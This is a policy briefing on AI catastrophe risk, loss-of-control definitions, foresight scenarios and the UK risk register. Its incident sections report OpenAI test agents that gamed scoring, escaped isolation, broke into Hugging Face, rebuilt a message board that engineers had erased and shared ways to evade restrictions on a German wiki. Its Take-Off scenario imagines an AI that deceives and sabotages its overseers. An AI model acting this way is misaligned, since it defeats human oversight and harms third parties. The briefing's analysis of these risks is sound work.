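Suppose a grid operator uses AI to forecast demand and route power. The system has worked well for two years, and the company has cut the number of engineers on each shift. On a day hotter than any in its training data, the system underestimates the load on several lines, but the screen looks normal. The lines overload and switch off automatically, and their power moves to neighbouring lines, which then overload too. Other operators that bought the same system may make the same mistake in the same hour.

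CNAS lists several reasons why staff might not stop a system failure. People tend to accept a computer's answer over other evidence, which is known as automation bias. In a tightly coupled system, one process follows another so closely that a failure spreads before anyone can react. Staff who rarely run the system by hand also lose the skill to do so. More automation improves routine performance but makes the outcome worse when the automation fails, which is called the "lumberjack effect" because a taller tree falls harder.

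The August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada followed much the same course without AI. Alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working, and the operators did not realise. Within 90 minutes three transmission lines had sagged into trees and switched off, and soon afterwards about 50 million people lost power. Investigators concluded that the operators could have prevented the wider collapse by cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron in time.

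Markets fail faster than water systems but are easier to stop, because an exchange can suspend trading while people work out what happened. Water company staff have much less room for error because they have to keep the supply running. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a large automated sell order helped to push the Dow Jones index down by nearly 1,000 points, much of it within minutes. A five-second pause in one futures market halted the slide there, and prices recovered most of the loss that afternoon. AI could make such crashes larger if many firms relied on a few similar models, which might all sell on the same signal.

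These cases are good evidence that automated systems fail in cascades and that staff may notice late, but weaker evidence about general-purpose AI, which played no part in them. In 2024 CNAS judged that organisations had barely begun to build advanced AI into high-risk services, so the danger depends largely on what operators have let it do since.

Operators make that choice before anything goes wrong. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggest examining a system's deployment context (what it is for, and what else would fail with it), its affordances (what it can reach) and its permissions (what it may do). The grid company could let the system read sensors but not operate switches, or let it operate them only within limits that engineers set. Each restriction slows the work somewhat or requires some extra labour, and Stix and colleagues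 expect that operators will face growing economic pressure to give AI systems more freedom.

### A military crisis at machine speed

In a military crisis, a mistake spreads when the other side reacts to it. Two rival states might each use AI to combine satellite and radar reports and recommend a response. During a tense week, one system could mistake an exercise for preparations to attack, leading commanders to put their forces on higher alert as a precaution. The rival's system would then detect the change and recommend the same. Each side would treat the other's precautions as a reason to take more of its own, and both would cut the time they allow for checking because neither wants to be slower. Analysts call an extreme version of this a "flash war", in which automated systems exchange fire before leaders understand what is happening.

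In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles because its satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified a British and an American aircraft. Nobody caught the errors in time, and the batteries shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen.

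A rule that a human must approve every strike helps only if that person has time, a second source of information and the authority to refuse. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and leaders get only part of that time to decide. AI could help them by filtering out false alarms or finishing the analysis sooner. Saving five minutes this way makes an accidental war less likely if leaders spend the time checking the warning, but not if planners bring the deadline for a response forward by five minutes.

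Leaders can also call their opponents and agree on limits in peacetime. CNAS recommends that the United States and its allies build on their existing work on norms for autonomous weapons and for AI in nuclear command. Evidence for the scenario is thin because governments keep their systems and near misses secret. The best-known cases are decades old and involved much simpler automation. They justify concern about speed and misplaced trust, but they can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to start a war.

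### Losing control of an advanced system

An engineer who notices a faulty forecast can switch the forecasting system off. Loss of control begins when that stops working.

The initial failure may be misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. Either does little damage if the system cannot reach anything important. The failure spreads if the system has, or can obtain, computing power, passwords and permission to act, and if it can enlist other AI systems or hide what it is doing. People can still withdraw its access or take servers offline, but this becomes more disruptive as dependence on the system grows, and officials may hesitate to shut down something that hospitals or ports rely on. In a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux that Stix and colleagues discuss, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, severely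 slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

Stix and colleagues use "state of vulnerability" for a future in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough capability and access to cause loss of control once something triggers it. This state would presumably arrive sooner if AI progressed as fast as in the UK government's take-off scenario. Stix and colleagues think it highly likely that society would eventually face a loss-of-control threat, because no one could rule out malfunctions even if developers solved misalignment.

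That argument is reasonable, but a minister cannot tell from it when a catastrophe might happen. A 1% chance each year adds up to 63% over a century but less than 10% over a decade. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the likelihood of any scenario, so their argument is a better case for standing precautions than for an urgent warning.

### Three degrees of loss of control

Whether loss of control has already happened depends on which definition officials use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, it occurs only if systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that deleted a company's database despite instructions to change nothing. The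 EU definition, read literally, covers this incident, but the International Report's does not, because people easily regained control.

Stix and colleagues warn that without a usable definition, people may be "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control. False alarms could make the subject seem remote and speculative, and officials could then miss a real early warning. They therefore propose three degrees of loss of control, distinguished by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm).

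| Degree | Harm and containment | Boundary | Example | Concrete scenarios found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | An AI agent buys something without the user's consent | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard and costly to contain, but possible | From $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | An AI system escalates a conflict into mutual bombing | 8 |
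| Strict loss of control | Maximum damage, impossible to contain | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction | 4 |

They don't count Deviation as loss of control at all. To draw the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then converted each estimate into a score out of 100:

Score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion).

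On this scale, a tenfold increase in damage adds only about seven points. Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62, and the least damaging of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71. The top of the scale is only 38 points above the lower boundary but represents nearly 400,000 times as much damage. Anyone who shows the graph to a minister should explain that small differences in score represent large differences in damage.

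The lower boundary comes from a 2011 American assessment of national risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The assessment used a threshold of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. A $500 million AI accident would therefore count only as a Deviation, although a flood that cost the same would have been a national-level event.

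A more serious weakness of the graph is that Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for both severity and persistence, so it cannot separate a very damaging failure that staff end in an hour from a less damaging one that nobody manages to stop. They acknowledge that economic damage may not be the perfect measure and that their boundaries are inexact. The three degrees are still useful in a briefing, because a speaker who uses them has to say how large an event is and whether people could recover from it.

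### The Hugging Face break-in

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems still lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. Models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable.

Five months later, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The company intended its agents, each a running copy of a model with its own task, to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents instead exchanged messages through a shared internal service, found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI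 models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

The agents attacked another company without human direction, and the attack did not raise their scores. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, so they looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In a first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as seeking the test's answers. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, since many had already worked out the answers but wrongly believed that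 the scorer would check their methods. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and then joined it, while others refused.

The harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI found that its agents had also copied some private test data into public view and, in the same incident, used four accounts on four other services. Neither company has reported physical harm to anyone.

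OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. One team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access during training in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Engineers repaired the shared service, which erased the messages, but agents set up a new board soon after the company restarted its tests. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. By the time an alarm led to an investigation on 19 July, agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

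Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to a model it could run on its own machines. A government's incident responders could face the same refusals and would need to arrange a suitable model beforehand.

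Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July, announced this the next day and published a full report on 26 August, the same day METR published its own. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' work. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, which left out most of the intrusion into its own network, and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgements about drafting and redactions.

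### The German wiki

The second case began in May but became public only in September. Geo News' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how OpenAI's agents turned DseWiki, a German site for programmers, into a message board. Anyone can edit the site, and agents made more than 15,000 edits. They exchanged ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, agents created backups.

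The known harm is slight. Messages filled a little-used website, and a moderator had to clear them. The researchers who found the edits also saw attempts to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London regarded these as attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed that.

This case damaged confidence in disclosure more than the Hugging Face attack did. Researchers from Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. On 5 September, the company acknowledged the incident and the need for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

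Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that no American law required OpenAI to tell anyone about the incident, and the company had declined to answer two members of Congress who asked about similar cases. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when. European rules are also open to dispute. Nolan writes that providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the deadlines in the EU's code do not cover this kind of event.

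*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other researchers soon traced agents to at least 12 more sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher and a crime statistics service run by the FBI. Agents collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to download the FBI's figures. A briefing that mentions the FBI should add that the figures were public and that no one found a break-in to a private FBI database. The researchers believe these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had allowed these agents to use the web, so they did not have to escape to reach the sites.

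### Warning shot or engineering failure

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The incidents show that AI agents can take harmful action that no person ordered, coordinate it across hundreds of copies and resume it after staff have cleaned up. They also show that a leading developer can overlook this for weeks. Both findings go beyond what Bengio and colleagues could report in February.

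The incidents don't show a path to mass harm. The agents were pursuing test scores, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were trying to hurt anyone. They reached data and servers, but not the equipment that controls power or water. Activity on the message board fell as OpenAI's test runs ended, which suggests that the agents still depended on the company to run them. Reported losses are far below $1.4 billion, so both incidents are Deviations by cost. They are harder to classify by persistence, and the graph hides such cases because it uses one figure for both cost and persistence. Before the incidents, Stix and colleagues had written that some Deviations might be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse.

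People who regard AI accidents as ordinary engineering failures can explain nearly everything in this incident without supposing that the models went rogue. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, rewarded passing scores, removed safeguards, connected the agents to a service with unknown flaws and left its monitoring off. Cheating for reward is a familiar fault in AI training, and OpenAI illustrates it with a boat-racing program that circled to collect points and never finished the course. The remedies are familiar too. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. On this view, governments should require better isolation, monitoring and incident reporting, as they do for other hazardous technologies, and should not treat a badly run test as a sign that AI will cause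 human extinction.

This is a good account of the causes, and it identifies practical remedies. It is less reassuring about the consequences, because engineering failures can be catastrophic, as Chernobyl was. Unlike a faulty valve, these agents also worked around a repair, rebuilding their message board after engineers had removed it. The agents in the German case were working on other tasks, which weakens the claim that the problem was limited to hacking tests. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* criticises observers for not facing the implications of the Hugging Face attack, though its writer discloses that their fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

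The two sides disagree most about whether safeguards will keep improving faster than agents' ability to get round them. A hundredfold reduction on one test cannot settle that. OpenAI also expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon. Companies with smaller security teams will then have to avoid the same mistakes.

### Why accidents are harder to brief

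Officials can ask intelligence agencies about an attacker's intentions, threaten retaliation or prosecute, but none of this works on an accident. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins points out that hacking law depends on someone knowingly breaking in, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. The Federation of American Scientists' formula multiplies by a threat term that includes intentions, so an official who applied it literally would have to score an accident at zero or treat a piece of software as the enemy.

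There are few precedents, and companies hold the best evidence. Officials can inspect flood damage themselves, but after the Hugging Face attack they depended on OpenAI's account and on investigators to whom OpenAI had given access. They might never have heard of the German case if volunteers had not gone looking. Accidents abroad may be even harder to learn about. CNAS argued in 2024 that AI catastrophes were especially likely to begin in China, citing the Chinese government's censorship of information about accidents and its record of mismanaging crises. However, the 2026 incidents began at an American company, which also said nothing publicly about one of them until journalists reported it.

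It is also unclear which department is responsible for an AI accident. An AI system misbehaving inside a company's test network has not yet interrupted any service on the British list of lead departments. An adviser can partly avoid this problem by presenting an infrastructure accident as a blackout or a payments failure, but for loss of control, that approach identifies a department only once the harm has begun.

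## Building a set of possible futures

Whether a stolen AI model could cause a regional blackout in 2030 depends on how capable models are by then, who can download them and how many control rooms rely on AI. Nobody knows these things yet, and officials cannot prepare for every combination. Foresight teams therefore look for critical uncertainties, which are important factors whose outcomes are unknown. They work out which outcomes could occur together, choose a few of these combinations and write a story about each. The Government Office for Science, which supports the UK government's chief scientific adviser, has done this twice for AI.

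### From 32 combinations to five

The office prepared its first set of scenarios in 2023, in time for the Bletchley summit. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), the team consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. It listed 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: the capability of AI, access to it, its safety, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each group, the team defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On access, for example, a few large technology companies control the leading models in one outcome, and many start-ups and open-source projects compete in the other.

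Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2^5 = 32 combinations. To reduce them, the team checked all 40 pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties and rejected those that could not plausibly occur together. Each pair appears in eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still go either way (2^3 = 8), so rejecting a few pairs rules out many combinations. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

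The experts chose the final five scenarios as futures worth discussing, so their choice is not evidence that those scenarios are likely. The other eight had also passed the coherence check, and a policy could still fail in one of them. The office acknowledged that using only two extremes for each uncertainty was unrealistically simple. It restored some detail at the end by writing full stories and scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

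### Six scales and five stories

AI improved quickly after that. In March 2024, leading models could complete software tasks of about four minutes half the time, and by February 2026 they could do the same with 12-hour tasks. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), produced with help from the AI Security Institute and the science department, replaced the first set of scenarios in June. The team added labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty because how widely people use AI is a separate question from how many workers it replaces.

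The scores run from the lowest to the highest outcome that the office considers plausible for 2030. Even a 1 for capability therefore means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and even a 5 for security includes some malicious use. Six five-point scales allow 5^6 = 15,625 profiles, and the office wrote up five of them.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
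|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can be good or bad, so adding up the scores in a row would be meaningless. A 5 for security means that systems behave as intended and misuse is less severe, but a 5 for labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. A 5 for distribution means that small companies can compete more easily, but also that attackers have strong models.

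### Reading Open Frontier and Take-Off

Slower progress can still be dangerous, as a comparison of Open Frontier and Slow Burn shows. Both score 1 for capability, and their descriptions of what AI can do are nearly identical. But security is 4 in Slow Burn, where defenders generally keep up with attackers, and 2 in Open Frontier. Wider access is one reason for the gap. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with closed ones, and users can easily remove their safeguards. AI can run cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and hostile groups often disrupt critical infrastructure.

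The story is much vaguer about biological weapons. Malicious actors "could" use the scientific abilities of open models to cause serious harm, but none do, so a health official has no outbreak or casualty figure to plan for.

In Open Frontier, operators also occasionally lose control of AI systems, some of which then coordinate many copies, gather resources and evade shutdown. A month after the office published the scenario, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran on 2026 models, which fall below even a 1 on the office's capability scale. The attack therefore supports the idea that agents can cause trouble without dramatic further progress. It doesn't support the link between loss of control and open models, because the agents came from a closed developer's own tests.

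Take-Off combines the highest score for capability with the lowest scores for security and cooperation. From 2029, leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most advanced system acquired hidden goals of resisting control and gaining influence during training. It now runs critical systems and secretly sabotages work that might limit it. It deceives people so well that incidents look isolated and repairs seem to succeed. Humans still sign off on major decisions, but they struggle to understand the recommendations they approve.

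This story combines high adoption (4) with low security (1), although the office expects people to trust insecure systems less. Few people in the story realise how insecure the system is, and leaders who fear losing a race with China dismiss the warnings. A minister in that world could not treat heavy use and few visible accidents as evidence of safety. An American public-private partnership controls the best systems and gives its Five Eyes intelligence allies, including the UK, limited access several months after the US government gets access.

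Neither story includes a catastrophe with a date and a death toll. In Take-Off, the worst harms appear only in a short outlook to 2040, which describes what AI systems or people misusing them might do. By 2030 that world is close to what Stix and colleagues call a state of vulnerability, in which a trigger could cause loss of control. Emergency planners need a specific event, like those in the reasonable worst-case scenarios of a risk register, so they would have to write one themselves.

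### What changed between the two sets

Annex C of the 2026 report matches the new scenarios to the old ones. Open Frontier develops "AI 'Wild West'", with capability lowered from 3 to 1 so that it represents a slowdown. For Transformation Economy, the office raised adoption from 3 to 5, because AI could hardly displace so many workers unless most firms used it. Take-Off develops "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", which scored 4 for safety even though it included misaligned AI. The office cut that score to 1 and lowered cooperation from 2 to 1. The annex also lists Slow Burn's access score as 2, but the scenario itself lists it as 3, so anyone copying the scores should take them from the scenarios.

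Take-Off also absorbed a scenario named "Unpredictable Advanced AI", in which highly capable open-source models caused serious harm through both misuse and accidents. The old set had two futures with the most open access, with capability scores of 3 and 5, but in the new set that level of access appears only with a capability score of 1. A biosecurity official who worries about very capable models that anyone can download now has to construct that future separately.

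Augmented Growth is entirely new. In this scenario, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, people stay involved in most decisions, and the economy booms. In 2023 the office deliberately left out any largely favourable scenario because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action, which the scenarios excluded. No scenario in the 2023 set scored above 3 for cooperation. The 2026 team wanted to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities and to show that AI safety could improve a great deal.

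The added scenario is useful because it shows officials which conditions accompany a good outcome as well as a bad one. However, safety improves in it only after dangerous incidents force governments and companies to act. The scenario also fits poorly with the office's rule against including UK policy. Allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" agree on safety standards, and it is hard to see how the UK could join them without a policy of its own.

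### The cost of each design choice

The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely any scenario is, which stops a workshop from turning into an argument about odds. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* gives another reason: neither AI expertise nor forecasting produces reliable predictions about AI, so strategists should also compare policies across several plausible futures.

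Spending decisions still depend on how likely each scenario is. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million, prevents a £5 billion loss in Take-Off and does nothing in the other scenarios. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 2%. Officials who have no figure may give each scenario 20% without saying so, or treat the middle one as the forecast. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute wrote four scenarios for 2030 and asked forecasters for probabilities. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warn against treating the results as fully authoritative.

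Leaving UK policy out of the futures lets officials add their own policies and see what difference they make. It also makes the futures bleaker than they need be. In its first report, the Government Office for Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Ministers would therefore be wrong to read the Take-Off future as a forecast of what will happen whatever the government does.

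The stories are meant to challenge what officials already expect. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, similarly chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* partly because they were thought-provoking. But a sceptical reader may dismiss an extreme story, and a worried reader may remember nothing else. When the British office commissioned research on its first set of stories, members of the public found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities.

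### How officials use the scenarios

In a stress test, officials apply the same policy to every scenario and look for where it fails. Suppose a department wants to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks by requiring developers to block dangerous requests. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users, so two good filters would cover most of the market. Open models about 18 months behind would still help attackers, though. In Open Frontier, the policy largely fails because attackers can download a model and remove its filter. In Take-Off, the leading models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, but a filter on users' requests would not stop a system that pursues its own aims. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would stop some attackers in all three futures, so the department might start with that.

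Backcasting starts from a future that officials want and works back through the steps needed to reach it. If they want every hospital to be able to run for a week without outside power or AI by the end of 2030, they might need to install equipment in 2029, secure the money in 2028 and survey the hospitals in 2027. They also separate the steps that the UK controls from those it can only influence.

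Officials can then add a shock, which the office suggests doing by asking what would happen if a policy failed, a trend stopped or something unexpected occurred. In one of its examples, governments and leading developers agree on safety checks, but the checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses. Teams ask whether the shock makes any scenario more likely and what they would need to have ready. A tabletop exercise can start from the same material.

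The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the framework. It assumed high AI capability and asked how three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, would each affect patients, staff and the health and care systems. It then tested its versions of the scenarios in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others. This is a sensible way to plan services, but the adaptation would be little help to an official preparing for an AI-assisted outbreak. It leaves out Open Frontier, the scenario with the most widespread misuse, and redefines the security uncertainty as whether governance can manage risk without constraining competitiveness.

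### A workshop that chose the extremes

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* from three uncertainties. AI capability could follow five paths, from a stall to exponential growth. Humans might or might not be able to control the systems reliably. There could be many leading developers, two close rivals or a single leader. Together, these possibilities give 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3).

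Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme cases, rather than holding a vote, because they considered these cases harder to handle and more neglected. They skipped AI of roughly human ability because they expected superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability, to follow almost at once. Three of their five scenarios involve superintelligence: rival systems under human control, a single system under human control, and one or more systems that nobody can control. They think human control of superintelligence by 2030 is highly unlikely, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

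This selection reveals gaps that the British set does not. For an uncontrollable system, Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose emergency plans to isolate or destroy the data centre where it runs, shut down the internet if necessary and keep society going with analogue backups. However, a minister who sees superintelligence in three of the five scenarios may conclude that it will probably arrive by 2030, which does not follow because the scenarios were chosen for being extreme. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance within five years, a figure given as an illustration rather than an estimate, would make it irresponsible to have no plan. This argument is persuasive for cheap preparations, such as deciding who could order a shutdown, but weaker for very costly ones.

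Cass-Beggs and da Mota's mildest scenario assumes almost no progress in AI capability between 2026 and 2030, which is less than any scenario in the British set. They call this highly unrealistic but use it to isolate the effects of wider AI use. Criminals and terrorists still cause serious harm in the scenario because defenders adopt AI too slowly. Like Open Frontier, it suggests that governments should prepare for misuse whether or not AI keeps improving quickly.

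### One story told in detail

*AI 2027* (2025) follows a single line of events month by month, then splits into two endings. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research while China steals one of its models and tries to catch up. In one ending, the company slows down and regains control of its AI. In the other, it keeps racing, and AI wipes out humanity.

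In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author explains that the year in the story's title was the single most likely one for its events, not the median, which the events were equally likely to fall before or after. The co-author suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning progress would be slower in about four futures out of five. A briefing that uses the story should include this caveat.

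The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, whose own forecasters studied the group's models. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

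According to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's pace by August. At 75%, developments that take 12 months in the story take 16, and the automated coder arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028. By the update's assessment, the story was right about the automation of coding in early 2026 and about how far Chinese models would trail. It was wrong about China merging its AI projects by the middle of the year, and it overestimated how prominent AI would become in a public opinion survey. The AI Futures Project was grading its own work and acknowledges that the pace depends on which measures it includes, so outsiders might grade the story less favorably.

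### Why detail persuades, and what it is good for

Adding an event to a story makes the whole story less likely. Suppose a story has six steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all six happen is 0.7^6, or about 12%, and a seventh step at 70% reduces it to about 8%.

People often judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail, although added detail cannot raise its probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the year ahead. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, which cannot be right because every future with both events also contains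 the suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. A minister who hears a vivid account of an AI takeover, with dates and named companies, could make the same mistake.

The opposite mistake is to treat 12% as the chance of the catastrophe. A story describes only one route, and there may be others, so its probability is a minimum for the outcome, provided that the estimates behind it are sound. If five independent routes each had a 12% chance, the chance that at least one would happen is 1 − 0.88^5, or about 47%. The later steps in a story may also be much more likely once the early ones have occurred. With three steps at 70% and three at 95%, the chance of the whole story is about 29%.

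The best defence of detailed stories is that they reveal faults that a general description hides. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. To write such a story about a proposal to pause AI training after a serious warning sign, the writer has to decide who notices the sign, who has the authority to order a pause, how long that takes and what a rival country does in the meantime. A writer who only gives security a score of 1 can skip these questions. AI Futures Project applied the idea in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the story as a wish list and not a prediction, which makes it close to backcasting.

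The conjunction problem matters little for this use. If a plan fails in one plausible story because nobody has the authority to act, officials have found a real fault, even if the rest of that story never happens. Success in one story is much weaker evidence that the plan works, because the writer chose both the events and the plan. To find out whether it would work under other conditions, officials need to test it against several different futures.

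## How a national risk register treats AI

Each entry in the UK's National Risk Register has a score and an owner, an official whose department must plan for the event, whereas no department has to prepare for a foresight scenario. The 2026 edition has 95 entries, up from 89 in 2025, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article by BCI, a professional body for business continuity managers. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the government added seven risks and, because the UK now relies less on Russian gas, removed the risk of a disruption to its supply.

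### From a scenario to a square on the matrix

The government describes its method in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a short introduction for new readers. One of the seven additions, a cyberattack on data infrastructure, shows how the method works. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives details of this risk.

Every risk in the register has a designated owner in the lead department, as Jake Richards (2025) confirmed in *Ministry of Justice*, a written answer to Parliament. The owner starts the process by proposing a reasonable worst-case scenario. In this case, the scenario is a sophisticated attack on one or more colocation data centres, which are buildings where many organisations keep their servers. The attackers copy customer records and intellectual property. Basic recovery takes days or weeks, but restoring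 all the information could take years. The method excludes highly unlikely extremes, which would presumably include an attack that destroyed every data centre in the country.

Panels of experts from industry, local bodies, charities, universities and government then challenge the assessment. The government wants them to prevent groupthink. The panels may also correct for self-interest, since a department could score a risk high to win funding or low to avoid awkward questions about its plans.

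Next, assessors estimate the likelihood of an attack by weighing the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition. They put the likelihood of the data centre attack at 5–25%, or 4 on the five-point scale. They also judge the harm on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The most severe consequences drive the overall score. This attack could kill up to 200 people, injure up to 400 and cost hundreds of millions of pounds, so its impact is "moderate", or 3. The two scores place it on a five-by-five matrix that planners use to compare it with floods, heatwaves and pandemics.

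Verbal labels for a risk can mislead even when the probability is clear. The government's guide calls the 5–25% chance of a pandemic "High", while Infosecurity Magazine calls the same range "highly unlikely". Both labels are defensible, because 5–25% is high for a national disaster and low for an everyday event. But a minister who hears only one could draw the wrong conclusion.

### An attack and an accident in the same column

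The government assesses malicious risks over two years and all others over five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. Two risks with the same likelihood score can therefore have very different chances of happening in any one year.

In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, which accompanies the 2023 edition, likelihood means the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. Call that chance P, the number of years n, and the chance in a single year p. If the chance is the same every year and one year does not affect the next, the chance of getting through all n years without the event is (1 − p)^n. That must equal 1 − P, so

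p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

For an attack at the bottom of the 5–25% band, the annual probability p is 1 − 0.95^(1/2), or about 2.5%. For an accident at the same point, p is 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1%. The table shows the annual probability for every band.

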